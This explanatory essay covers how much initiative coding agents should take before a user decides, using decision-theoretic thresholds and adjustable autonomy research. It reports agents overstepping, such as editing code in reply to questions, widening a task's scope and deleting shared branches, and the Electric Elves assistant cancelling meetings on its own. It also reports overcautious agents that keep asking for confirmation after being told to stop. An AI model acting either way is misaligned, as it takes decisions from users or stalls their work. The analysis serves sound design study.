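# How much initiative coding agents should take before the user has decided

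## What it means for a coding agent to act before the user has decided

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Programmers direct it by typing requests in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The agent can reply with text or change the user's project, and it often has to choose between the two based on one short sentence. Its initiative is how far it goes on its own judgement about what the user wants. Premature action is when the agent changes something before the user has decided whether or how it should change.

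Suppose a programmer runs the tests on a web application, sees one fail, and types "Why does the login test fail?" The agent reads the test and the code behind it and finds that the test expects people who sign in to land on the home page, but a change made last week sends them to a dashboard. The agent can now explain this and stop, explain it and offer a fix, or edit the code so that the test passes and report what it did. The programmer might be glad of the edit. But the agent could make the test pass either by updating the test or by restoring the old redirect, and the question doesn't show which the programmer would choose, or whether they want either today.

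### How a turn runs and where it can stop

The model only produces text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies its tools, instructions and permission rules and carries out the actions the model requests. Claude Code and Codex are, strictly speaking, harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle a coding agent repeats. The harness combines the user's message with its instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user, which ends the turn. A turn is therefore everything the agent does from receiving a user's message until it stops. As Bolin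 points out, the main product of a turn is often the code the agent writes or edits on the user's machine, and the closing message only reports it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work within a turn into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. A question about the code may need only the first phase, while a bug fix goes through all three repeatedly. An agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. An agent asked "Why does the login test fail?" starts with nearly the same steps. The two tasks diverge only at the edit, when the agent has already diagnosed the problem and editing is the next step in its usual routine.

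An agent ordinarily stops when it has finished its answer, which hands control back to the user. It can also stop earlier to ask a clarifying question, meaning one whose answer could change what it does. In Claude Code, the model can ask up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, and the work pauses mid-turn until the user replies. A permission prompt also pauses the work, but in this case the harness requests approval for one particular command or edit. The user can approve it, change it, or refuse and explain why, and Anthropic notes that the agent may adjust its approach after reading the explanation.

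The agent can also stop after proposing a plan. In plan mode, it reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes down what it would do, but it does not edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. The user can let the agent carry out the plan unattended, approve the plan but check each edit, or ask the agent to keep planning.

A permission prompt is a poor substitute for a clarifying question because it comes after the agent has chosen a course. If the agent in the login example asks only for permission to edit the test file, the programmer can refuse, but the agent has not asked whether the test or the redirect is at fault.

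### Initiative apart from capability and permission

Better models do not remove the problem. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user, and treats it as a choice separate from the agent's capabilities. An agent that must consult the user before every step has little autonomy, however capable it is, and even a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. The essay grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest.

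Initiative should vary from one request to the next, even when the product and its settings stay the same. The same agent should edit the code after "Fix the login test" but has much less reason to after "Why does the login test fail?" A model that reads code and conversation well may also be better at guessing what people mean, but its skill at finding the faulty redirect is not evidence of what the programmer wants done about it.

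It is just as easy to confuse what an agent is permitted to do with what the user wants. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default, with a second model, the classifier, reviewing riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that ordinary edits to files in the working directory skip this review because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control, the system that records every change to a project. That reason concerns the damage an edit might do, not whether anyone asked for it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not a directive, but edits to project files normally never reach the classifier. An agent can therefore answer the login question by rewriting the test without breaking any permission rule.

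### What the user has settled

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between desire and intention. A desire is one influence that a person weighs against others, while an intention settles what they will do and shapes further planning. In these terms, a user has decided once they have formed an intention. The programmer with the failing test presumably wants it to pass but may not have formed any intention about changing the code. An agent that acts on the desire skips the step at which the programmer would have weighed it.

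The case is clearest when the user has stated a decision, as in "The dashboard is right, so update the login test." The agent should update the test and report back, because asking a question first would only delay the work. A user who writes "Just explain it, I'll fix it myself" has been equally clear, and the agent should only explain.

Another user has decided but hasn't said so. This programmer made last week's change, knows that the test is out of date and wants it updated, but typed only the question because the rest seemed obvious. Ram and colleagues call such an intent underexpressed, meaning that the system has to recover a decision the user has already made. Their review of interactive AI systems finds several ways to do this, including proposing an interpretation for the user to correct, offering a short list of options, and asking narrow questions that each build on the last reply.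 A short list is easy to answer, but it fails if it leaves out what the user had in mind. The agent may also find the answer without asking, for instance in the project's written conventions or in the note attached to last week's change.

A third programmer has not decided, because they did not know about the new redirect and have to find out whether a colleague meant it. Ram and colleagues call this indeterminate, meaning that no answer exists yet, although the user would accept some outcomes and reject others. This programmer cannot answer "Should I change the test or the redirect?", so it is a bad opening question. It helps to explain the situation first, and then perhaps to give the options and what each would entail. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a proposal for assistants that help people find out what they want, models such users as having a general direction that becomes concrete only when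 the assistant brings up relevant possibilities. It also acknowledges that the assistant has more influence over what people want when they form their wishes entirely through the exchange. An edit already in place seems a strong influence of this kind, because a programmer who sees the test pass may never ask whether the redirect was a mistake.

Some open details don't need a decision from the user. If a fix needs a new variable, the programmer has probably not chosen a name for it and will accept any sensible one. Ram and colleagues call such gaps underconstrained, and the usual remedy is a default that the user can change. An agent should hold back on an undecided detail only if the user would reject some of the alternatives on seeing them.

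All of these people can type the same six-word sentence, or one very close to it. An agent has only the words, the conversation so far and the state of the project to tell them apart by. Explaining the failure and offering a fix works reasonably well for most of them, though the programmer who wanted the edit all along has to reply once more.

### Three forms of premature action

A coding agent most plainly acts before the user has decided when it treats a question as an order. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed landscape was the problem and changed the document's aspect ratio. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in 16:9 landscape, so the change had to be undone, and the developer still had no proper explanation of slide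 2.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, deliberately provoked the same behaviour by having a language model play a user who asks only "how" and "why" questions. When this user asked how feasible a change was, one agent replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change. Another agent, asked whether there was a better way to handle some builds, reasoned that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", and edited a file. The agent had some reason to think so, because people often phrase orders as questions, as in "Could you fix the login test?" An agent therefore can't rely on grammar alone and has to estimate what the user meant.

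An agent also acts before the user has decided when it picks one reading of a vague request without checking it. In another session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, which did not exist. The agent had also taken a question as an order, and these forms often overlap. The same mistake can do more harm in other cases. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel lines of work on a project. The agent searched the shared server for branches whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

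Agents also go beyond what the user has decided by widening the scope of a job. Tang and colleagues mention a developer who wanted a minimal database change, to let one column hold empty values, which the agent expanded into a full migration workflow. In the login example, an agent told to update the test would do so and then also reorganise the sign-in code because it looked untidy. Overreach is doing more than the user requested, or doing it to something the user did not mean.

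Tang and colleagues use "premature action" more narrowly, to mean acting before gathering enough information about the project. In one of their cases, an agent added a test expecting the year 1961 from a function that returns 1936. The developer had asked for more tests, so the user had already decided, but the agent didn't know the code well enough. Reading more of the code would have fixed that, but even reading all of it may not reveal a decision the user has not made.

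### Needless questions and stalled work

An agent that never acts without confirmation avoids all these mistakes but is tiresome to use. If the programmer types "Update the login test to expect the dashboard" and the agent responds with a plan and a request for approval, it is asking for a decision the programmer has already made. Tang and colleagues report cases where developers told their agents to stop asking for confirmation and the agents kept asking. Other questions, such as which testing library the project uses, are needless because the project's files contain the answer.

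The way an automatic method finds questions can lead it to ask unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for asking only when the user's input is needed, criticizes an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, for asking many such questions. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. This does locate ambiguity, but programs can differ in ways that matter to nobody, and asking about those differences doesn't help the user.

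A question also stops the work. In Claude Code the pause can last indefinitely, so a programmer who starts an agent before lunch may come back to find it stopped after two minutes to ask about a file name.

### What calibrated initiative requires

Calibrated initiative means acting, asking or waiting according to a sound estimate of what the user wants and how much harm each mistake would do. The term "calibrated" comes from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Likewise, when a calibrated agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that the user wants an edit, the user should want it in about 70 per cent of such cases.

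To decide whether to act, the agent needs both the estimate and a threshold, a level of confidence above which it acts. The threshold should depend on the consequences. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo an unwanted change to the login test in seconds. Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo changes to remote systems such as databases and deployments. Confidence of 70 per cent might be enough for editing a test but far too little for deleting branches on a shared server. Even an unwanted edit to the test takes the programmer time, because they have to notice it, read it and work out whether anything else changed.

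An agent can misjudge what the user wants or set the wrong threshold for acting, and either error can occur without the other. One agent may judge correctly that the programmer probably wants only an explanation, but edit anyway because it treats every reversible change as harmless. Another may have a sensible threshold but take nearly every "why" to mean "fix". Both will rewrite the login test, and their logs would look the same, but training to read intentions better would help only the second agent.

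## The expected cost of acting, asking and waiting

Interface designers knew the idea of a confidence threshold for acting in the 1990s, when they disagreed about how much software should do unprompted. Some wanted to build agents that watch what a person is doing and carry out tasks for them. Others favoured direct manipulation, in which the software responds only to the person's own clicks, drags and typing, and wanted to work on better controls instead. Pattie Maes, who built agents, and Ben Shneiderman, who championed direct manipulation, debated the question in print in 1997.

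In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz argued for interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the next step. He thought that agents often guessed badly at what people wanted, acted at bad moments and took too little account of the harm a mistake could do. He wanted them to act only when acting had a greater expected benefit to the user than doing nothing.

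### LookOut

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings in Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that the developers had initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

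Several of Horvitz's twelve principles concern uncertainty. If LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Horvitz reasoned that doing less, but correctly, gives people a useful start and leaves them nothing to undo. He also wanted to limit the disruption from wrong guesses. If the user ignored a question from LookOut, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the user could still bring LookOut back by clicking an icon.

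Horvitz's group also recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before offering help, because even a correct guess distracts someone who is still reading.

### The threshold for acting

Let G be the statement that the user has a certain goal, and let p be the probability that G is true, given the evidence the agent has. The agent can act or not act, and G can be true or false, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each one is:

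EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

EU(not act) = p × u(not act, G) + (1 − p) × u(not act, not G)

The agent should take the option with the higher expected utility. When p is low that is usually to hold back, and when p is high it is to act. The two options are equally good at one probability in between, which Horvitz calls p*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

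p* = W / (W + M)

Here W is what the user loses from an unwanted action, u(not act, not G) − u(act, not G), and M is what they lose when the agent fails to do something they wanted, u(act, G) − u(not act, G). If the two losses are equal, the agent should act whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. If taking an unwanted action is nine times as bad as failing to take a wanted one, it should act only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

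Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the user's circumstances. It rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if a wanted action isn't taken.

He then adds dialogue as a third option, with its own pair of utilities. Asking is usually less annoying than acting when the user does not have the goal, and usually a little worse than acting when they do. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user has the goal is middling, and the single threshold becomes two, a lower one between holding back and asking and an upper one between asking and acting.

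### The login test worked through

In the login test example, the programmer has asked, "Why does the login test fail?" Suppose the agent has found a note confirming that the team meant people to land on the dashboard. The agent then knows the test is out of date and is unsure only whether the programmer wants it to make the change. G is "the user wants it fixed now". The utilities below are illustrative.

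| What the agent does | Utility if G is true | Utility if G is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains and edits the test | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8p |
| Only explains | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |
| Asks before editing | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 − 0.05p |

An unwanted edit scores 0.2 because it takes up the programmer's time. Explaining without editing scores 0.4 if the programmer wanted the fix, because they have to send another message to get it.

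W is 0.8 and M is 0.6, so an agent that cannot ask should edit the test only when p is above 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. An agent that can ask should explain without editing when p is below about 0.27, ask when p is between about 0.27 and 0.76, and edit the test when p is higher. When p is 0.5, for example, the expected utility is 0.6 for editing, 0.7 for only explaining and 0.825 for asking.

Asking is sometimes the best option here only because it loses little utility. If both of its utilities fell by more than about 0.16, perhaps because the programmer has left for the day, asking would never be the best option and the threshold of 0.57 would apply again.

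The quality of the answer matters too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has dropped or failed to lift something and can either trust its own diagnosis of the failure or consult a person. The person gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, an unhelpful one 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent. At a moderate cost of asking, the robot should ask if its own diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time and act if they are right 80 per cent of the time. As the cost of asking rises from 1 to 3 to 6, the accuracy below which the robot should ask falls from 82 to 59 to 24 per cent. At a cost of 10 it should never ask. The right rate of asking therefore depends on the user and the task.

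### Actions that the user cannot undo

If the fix also permanently deletes login records from the live server, the utility of making it unasked when the programmer did not want it might be −4 instead of 0.2. (Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the whole scale does not change the thresholds.) The expected utility of acting becomes −4 + 5p, and the upper threshold rises from about 0.76 to about 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.27 because the utilities of explaining and asking have not changed.

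So an agent that is 80 per cent sure should edit the test file without asking, but should ask before it changes anything on the server. Developers can therefore let an agent take more initiative by making its actions easier to undo, for instance by having it work on a separate copy of the project. Its mistakes then do less harm, even though it understands the user no better.

Designers can easily set the utility of an unwanted edit too high because the programmer can always undo it. If they put it at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the agent would never ask, and it would edit the test whenever there was more than about a 14 per cent chance that the programmer wanted it to. It would respond to many "why" questions by changing the code. The difference between 0.9 and 0.2 is only the programmer's time and attention, which a designer who thinks mainly about lost data can easily overlook.

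Another advantage of a reversible action is that the agent can learn from the user's reaction to it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that counts this in favour of acting. It uses a language model to estimate what the user might want, how they would correct a wrong attempt, and how much better the next attempt would be. In a question-answering test with simulated users, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more. But this argument for acting first holds only where the user is likely to spot the mistake. A person can see at a glance that a chat answer has missed the point, but may not notice one wrong edit among twenty correct ones.

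On its own, the calculation could also justify an action the user never authorised if the expected benefit was large enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that can stay silent, ask, assist or act, rules this out by making authorisation a condition for acting, instead of weighing its absence against the benefits. If the agent does not know whether it may delete the records, it may ask for permission but may not delete them, however confident it is that the programmer would be pleased.

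### Which questions are worth asking

So far, asking has been a single option with a fixed utility, but an agent could ask many questions, and most are not worth the interruption. Decision theorists measure a question's worth by its value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. For each candidate question, the agent considers the possible answers and finds the best action for each. It averages the utilities of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, then subtracts the utility of the best action it could take now and the cost of asking. If no question scores above zero, the agent stops asking and acts.

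In the login example at a probability of 0.5, the agent's best option without asking is to explain, which has an expected utility of 0.7. If it could get a truthful answer without interrupting the programmer, it would do the right thing either way, for a utility of 1, so the information is worth 0.3. Asking has an expected utility of 0.825, so the interruption lowers utility by 0.175, but asking is still better than explaining by 0.125.

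A question is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied, even when the subject sounds important. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly in planning tasks such as routing vehicles and blending ingredients. Facts are hidden from the agent, and an optimisation program calculates how much the agent could lose, even with the safest plan, by not knowing whether a given fact holds. The loss is zero if the same plan is best either way. In one task, the return deadlines for two vehicles are missing from the records, but only one of them affects the best plan. In another, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit a sweet-maker can hope for but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it.

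Language models are not good at telling facts that change the best plan from similar-sounding facts that do not. The four models that Tang, Fan and colleagues tested uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that did not. These were not coding tasks, but a coding agent faces the same difficulty when it chooses between asking whether the dashboard was deliberate and asking who approved it.

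A good question must also be one the agent cannot answer for itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a rule for an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a busy person. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the person's effort in answering and the wait for their reply. After a certain number of failed searches, the agent should ask. If answering takes the person little effort, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

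In coding, many searches take almost no effort, and the agent may find the reason for the redirect in the project's history within seconds. But it can't learn from any file whether the programmer wants the test updated today. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in a revision of its plan-mode instructions for Codex, titled *plan prompt (#9975)*. Under these instructions, the agent should ask only about decisions that would materially change the plan, important assumptions, and information it cannot discover by exploring without making changes. It should ask early about preferences and trade-offs, because exploring will not settle them.

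### Notify, question, draft or stay silent

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, restate Horvitz's calculation for coding agents. The two authors work at Google Labs and have in mind an agent that follows a project continuously and may speak up before anyone has typed a request. At any moment it can notify the developer of something, ask a question, draft a piece of work such as a patch or a review comment, or stay silent. It should choose whichever option has the highest value of:

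expected usefulness of the outcome − cost of interrupting this developer now

The agent should learn both quantities for each developer from what they accept, postpone and dismiss. It could estimate how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as how fast the developer is editing and whether tests are running.

Bui and Evangelopoulos give the example of a payment company that plans to retire an old version of its service in two weeks. At first the developer is busy with an unrelated emergency and the agent sees only a release note, so it should stay silent. Once the developer starts work on the checkout code, the automated tests produce warnings and the team agrees to switch that week, the agent should notify them. If the developer then asks it to handle routine parts of the switch, it should draft the changes.

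Drafting a patch is useful even when the user has started the conversation. The agent could explain why the login test fails and show a patch that it has not applied. A programmer who wanted the fix can accept it at once, and one who did not can ignore it. If this were worth 0.9 in both cases, on the same illustrative scale as before, it would be better than asking, however likely the programmer was to want the fix. It would be the best option when that probability was between about 0.17 and about 0.88, with explanation alone better below that range and immediate editing better above it.

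An interruption is much less disruptive when the programmer has just asked a question, because they are already expecting a reply and a question at the end of it won't break their concentration. Bui and Evangelopoulos present no measured results, and they found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation describes a meaningful estimate of interruption cost. Their proposal describes how an agent could decide, but there is little sign that current products decide that way.

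### Where the utilities come from

Horvitz had to assign values to the outcomes of only one modest service, whereas a coding agent's actions range from renaming a variable to deleting a database. The same unwanted edit can also take one programmer a few seconds to fix and another an afternoon. The assigned values affect the thresholds. In the login example, raising the utility of an unwanted edit from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the upper threshold from about 0.76 to 0.64.

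Dong and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones, including agents that ask until their confidence passes a hand-tuned threshold, and it matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. This suggests that language models can estimate the probabilities well enough for the method to work. But programmers' requests don't include the other figures it needs. In the experiments, the researchers set the cost of each question and the stakes themselves, such as 10 points for a correct medical diagnosis and 1 for correctly guessing an animal.

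The threshold between acting and not acting depends only on the ratio of W to M, so a designer only has to judge how many times worse an unwanted action is than a missed one. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an assistant should offer help unprompted, for example, weighs the cost of a false alarm against the cost of missed help, and gives missed help less weight when the user probably doesn't need any. If the agent can also ask, the designer has to judge the cost of a question to the user as well.

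Designers can also set the thresholds directly without specifying utilities, or let users set them, as LookOut did. Horvitz notes that any such threshold still implies a set of utilities. An agent that edits files whenever it is more than half sure behaves as though an unwanted edit were no worse than a missed one, even if its designers don't believe that. If they state how bad they consider one error relative to the other, people can at least dispute that judgment.

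### Many guesses in one turn

LookOut made one guess about each email, whereas a coding agent may make dozens in a turn, many of which depend on earlier ones. Suppose it makes ten independent guesses about what the user wants, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. Each guess is above the threshold of 0.76, but the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the harm from a wrong start grows as an agent keeps working. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it partway through. In a test of tool use where the goal was missing, agents that received it after 10 per cent of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78 per cent of tasks. That fell to 50 per cent when the goal arrived after 30 per cent of the work, and to 39 per cent when it arrived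 after 70 per cent, which was no better than never receiving it. In a small set of code-repair tasks where a constraint was missing, success fell less, from 81 to 68 per cent, and even very late information was better than none. Code may be easier to rework than the other tasks, or a constraint may matter less to the early steps than a goal does.

Guesses also interact, so judging questions one at a time can mislead. In the vehicle-routing task that Tang, Fan and colleagues describe, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan for an agent that knows only the official records, but it does once the agent knows the other hidden facts. An agent that looks only one question ahead would therefore see no value in asking about the limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has this limitation.

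The figure of 11 per cent overstates the danger, because guesses are seldom independent and an agent that has understood the user's purpose will tend to get many of them right together. Some guesses, like the name of a new variable, also hardly matter. The agent should still apply the calculation to groups of guesses, giving most weight to those on which the most later work depends. In practice, this means settling the goal before the details. The agent can also write its main guesses into a plan, so that the user can correct several at once before any has had an effect. A plan does not help with guesses the agent does not realise it is making.

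### Goals that the user has yet to form

The most serious objection is that Horvitz treats the user's goal, G, as something that already exists but that the agent doesn't know. A programmer who hasn't yet heard about the redirect hasn't decided whether the test should change, so it is unclear what p is the probability of.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that mixed-initiative systems in general presuppose that the goals, the relevant considerations and the standards of success are already specified. An agent can then be confident, and even well calibrated, about the options it considers while missing something important about the task. In the login example, it might weigh updating the test against restoring the old redirect without considering that the dashboard shows new customers data they should not see.

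Programmers do change their minds as they work. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, reconstructed tasks from records of real coding sessions, and 87.6 per cent of the tasks relied on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised after the opening message. That figure does not measure how often developers were undecided at the start, because it includes requirements they already had in mind but had not typed. The researchers also kept only substantial tasks, which give developers more opportunity to change their minds. In a clearer case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a developer first wanted to hide a command from users and later decided to remove it entirely.

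The best reply is to redefine G as "the user would approve of this after seeing the alternatives" rather than "the user wants this now". Even an undecided programmer would accept some outcomes and reject others, so p is meaningful again. The agent also needs the option of showing the user something that would help them decide, and it must count what the user might learn as a benefit.

*DiscoverLLM* offers some evidence on what to show. Two small language models were instructed to help simulated users discover what they wanted. One mostly asked clarifying questions that the users could not answer, and in a drawing task the share of wishes it helped them discover fell from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent. The other offered concrete options, and in a creative-writing task its share rose from 35.2 to 39.0 per cent. The effects are small, and unlike the developer with the hidden command, these users never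 went back on a wish once they had discovered it. Still, the results favour showing an undecided programmer the possible fixes over asking an open question.

Even with G redefined, an edit already in place can influence what the programmer approves of. An agent that learned from such approvals would become more confident without understanding programmers any better. This is a reason to count approval only from programmers who have seen the alternatives, and to prefer showing a patch to applying it first.

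Kaur and colleagues reach a similar rule from their own premises: the less an agent can claim to understand a situation, the more reversible its interventions must be. They leave open how the agent should judge its own understanding. Raising the threshold gives limited protection here, because a probability estimate cannot account for possibilities the agent has not thought of. An explanation of what the agent checked and assumed can help more, because the programmer may notice what is missing.

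## Research on adjustable autonomy and the price of waiting for an answer

Horvitz's calculation assigns a fixed value to asking the user, which is reasonable only if the user replies promptly. LookOut's users could be expected to do so, because they were looking at the message it asked about. A programmer who starts a coding agent and goes into a meeting may reply in an hour or not at all, and the agent has to do something in the meantime.

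Research on adjustable autonomy studies systems in which control over a decision can pass between person and machine while the work goes on. The machine may hand a decision to the person, take it back if no answer comes, and hand it over again later. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a theory of such handovers after their own office assistant software had handled them badly.

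### The Electric Elves

The assistants made up a system called the Electric Elves, which served a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. Each member had a software agent, Friday, that could reschedule meetings, put its user forward for research talks and order lunch. Its hardest and most frequent task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Friday tracked people through their workstations and handheld computers, but their locations and intentions were often uncertain. The users usually had better information, but constant questions would have disrupted their work.

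The first version learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning algorithm used the answers to build one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests went well, but whenever the rules required Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had Friday act on its own after five minutes without a reply.

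Some dramatic failures followed. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and it later volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, under a learned rule that didn't account for the inconvenience to everyone else. The time limit ended the waiting by making Friday guess in cases that its rules reserved for the user.

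### Strategies for handing over control

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human and A gives it to the agent, so H(5)A means that the agent asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides alone. A third step, D, gains time by changing arrangements with other people, such as moving a meeting back 15 minutes. A strategy can combine several steps, such as asking, delaying the meeting, asking again and then deciding.

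To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what delay costs, and what each D step costs and gains. In a slightly simplified form, the expected utility of asking, waiting until time T and then acting is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × [Q(user) − C(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q(agent) − C(T)]

Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T, Q is the expected quality of a decision, and C is the accumulated loss from waiting. The first term covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide. The formula explains the trouble with the five-minute limit, because H(5)A does well when the agent decides about as well as the user but very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as good.

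The best strategy also varied with the user's location. People took about five minutes on average to answer a question at their workstation and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the calculated utility was 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, acting at once and asking first both scored 14.6, and adding a delay lowered the score to 7.7. A delay was most useful when the chance of a reply was moderate, because an extra 15 minutes makes little difference if the user is very likely to answer without it or very unlikely to answer even with it.

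The second version of Friday used this model to plan its strategies. Users could also impose fixed rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the planner looked for the best strategy that obeyed them. Ten people relied heavily on the system over seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the earlier disasters recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions that came a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the system's builders were among its users and there was no comparison group. The model also treated every reply as correct. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday marked them late and moved the meeting.

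### How long an agent should wait

An example shows when a time limit makes sense. Suppose a coding agent has to guess whether the login test or the redirect is at fault. If it guesses wrong 30 per cent of the time, and each wrong guess wastes 60 minutes of the programmer's time, guessing wastes an average of 18 minutes.

Suppose the agent asks, and replies arrive at a constant rate of one per 20 minutes. Each minute then has about a 5 per cent chance of bringing a reply that saves those 18 minutes. Waiting a minute therefore saves 0.9 minutes on average but delays the work by one, so the agent should guess straight away. If a wrong guess wastes 200 minutes instead, the expected loss from guessing is 60 minutes and each minute of waiting saves three on average, so the agent should wait.

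The agent could also wait for a limited time and then guess. The expected cost in minutes, counting both the delay and any wrong guess, would be:

| Longest wait before guessing | Wrong guess costs 60 minutes | Wrong guess costs 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 minutes | 18.4 | 51.2 |
| 20 minutes | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| 60 minutes | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| No limit | 20.0 | 20.0 |

A time limit is not the best choice in either column. With a constant reply rate, a user who has been silent for ten minutes is as likely to reply in the next minute as in the first, so if waiting was right at the start, it is still right. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result from their model: if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from delay does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back.

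So when every minute of delay is equally harmful, a time limit helps only if a reply grows less likely as time passes. It often does, because silence suggests that the programmer has left. Suppose a wrong guess loses 200 minutes, and the programmer is equally likely to have gone home or to be at their desk, replying at the same rate as before. After about 14 minutes of silence, the probability that they are still there has fallen from a half to a third. Another minute of waiting would then save no more time, on average, than it takes, so the agent should guess. If it had been 80 per cent sure at the start that they were there, it should have waited about 42 minutes.

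A limit on waiting can also help when a reply stays equally likely from minute to minute but delay does more harm as time passes, as it does before a release. If the first minute of waiting counted as one lost minute, and each later minute counted for a tenth of a minute more than the one before, the agent should give up after 20 minutes. For the Elves, the researchers assumed that the harm from keeping people in a meeting room grew exponentially, and most of the good strategies then ended with Friday deciding.

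### Agents that run in the background

Many coding agents now work unattended. According to Google's *FAQ* for its coding agent Jules, a programmer can submit a task, do something else and return when it is done. An agent like this can keep working after it asks a question. In the illustration where a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, waiting is worse than guessing by only a tenth of a minute per minute. If the agent can fill half of the wait with useful work that doesn't depend on the answer, the delay wastes half as much time and asking becomes the better choice.

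With the login test, the agent could ask about the redirect and repair unrelated tests while it waits. This is close to a D step, since Scerri and colleagues suggest reordering tasks as one way to gain time. It works best if the agent asks early, while independent work remains, and it fails if the other repairs turn out to depend on where users land after signing in.

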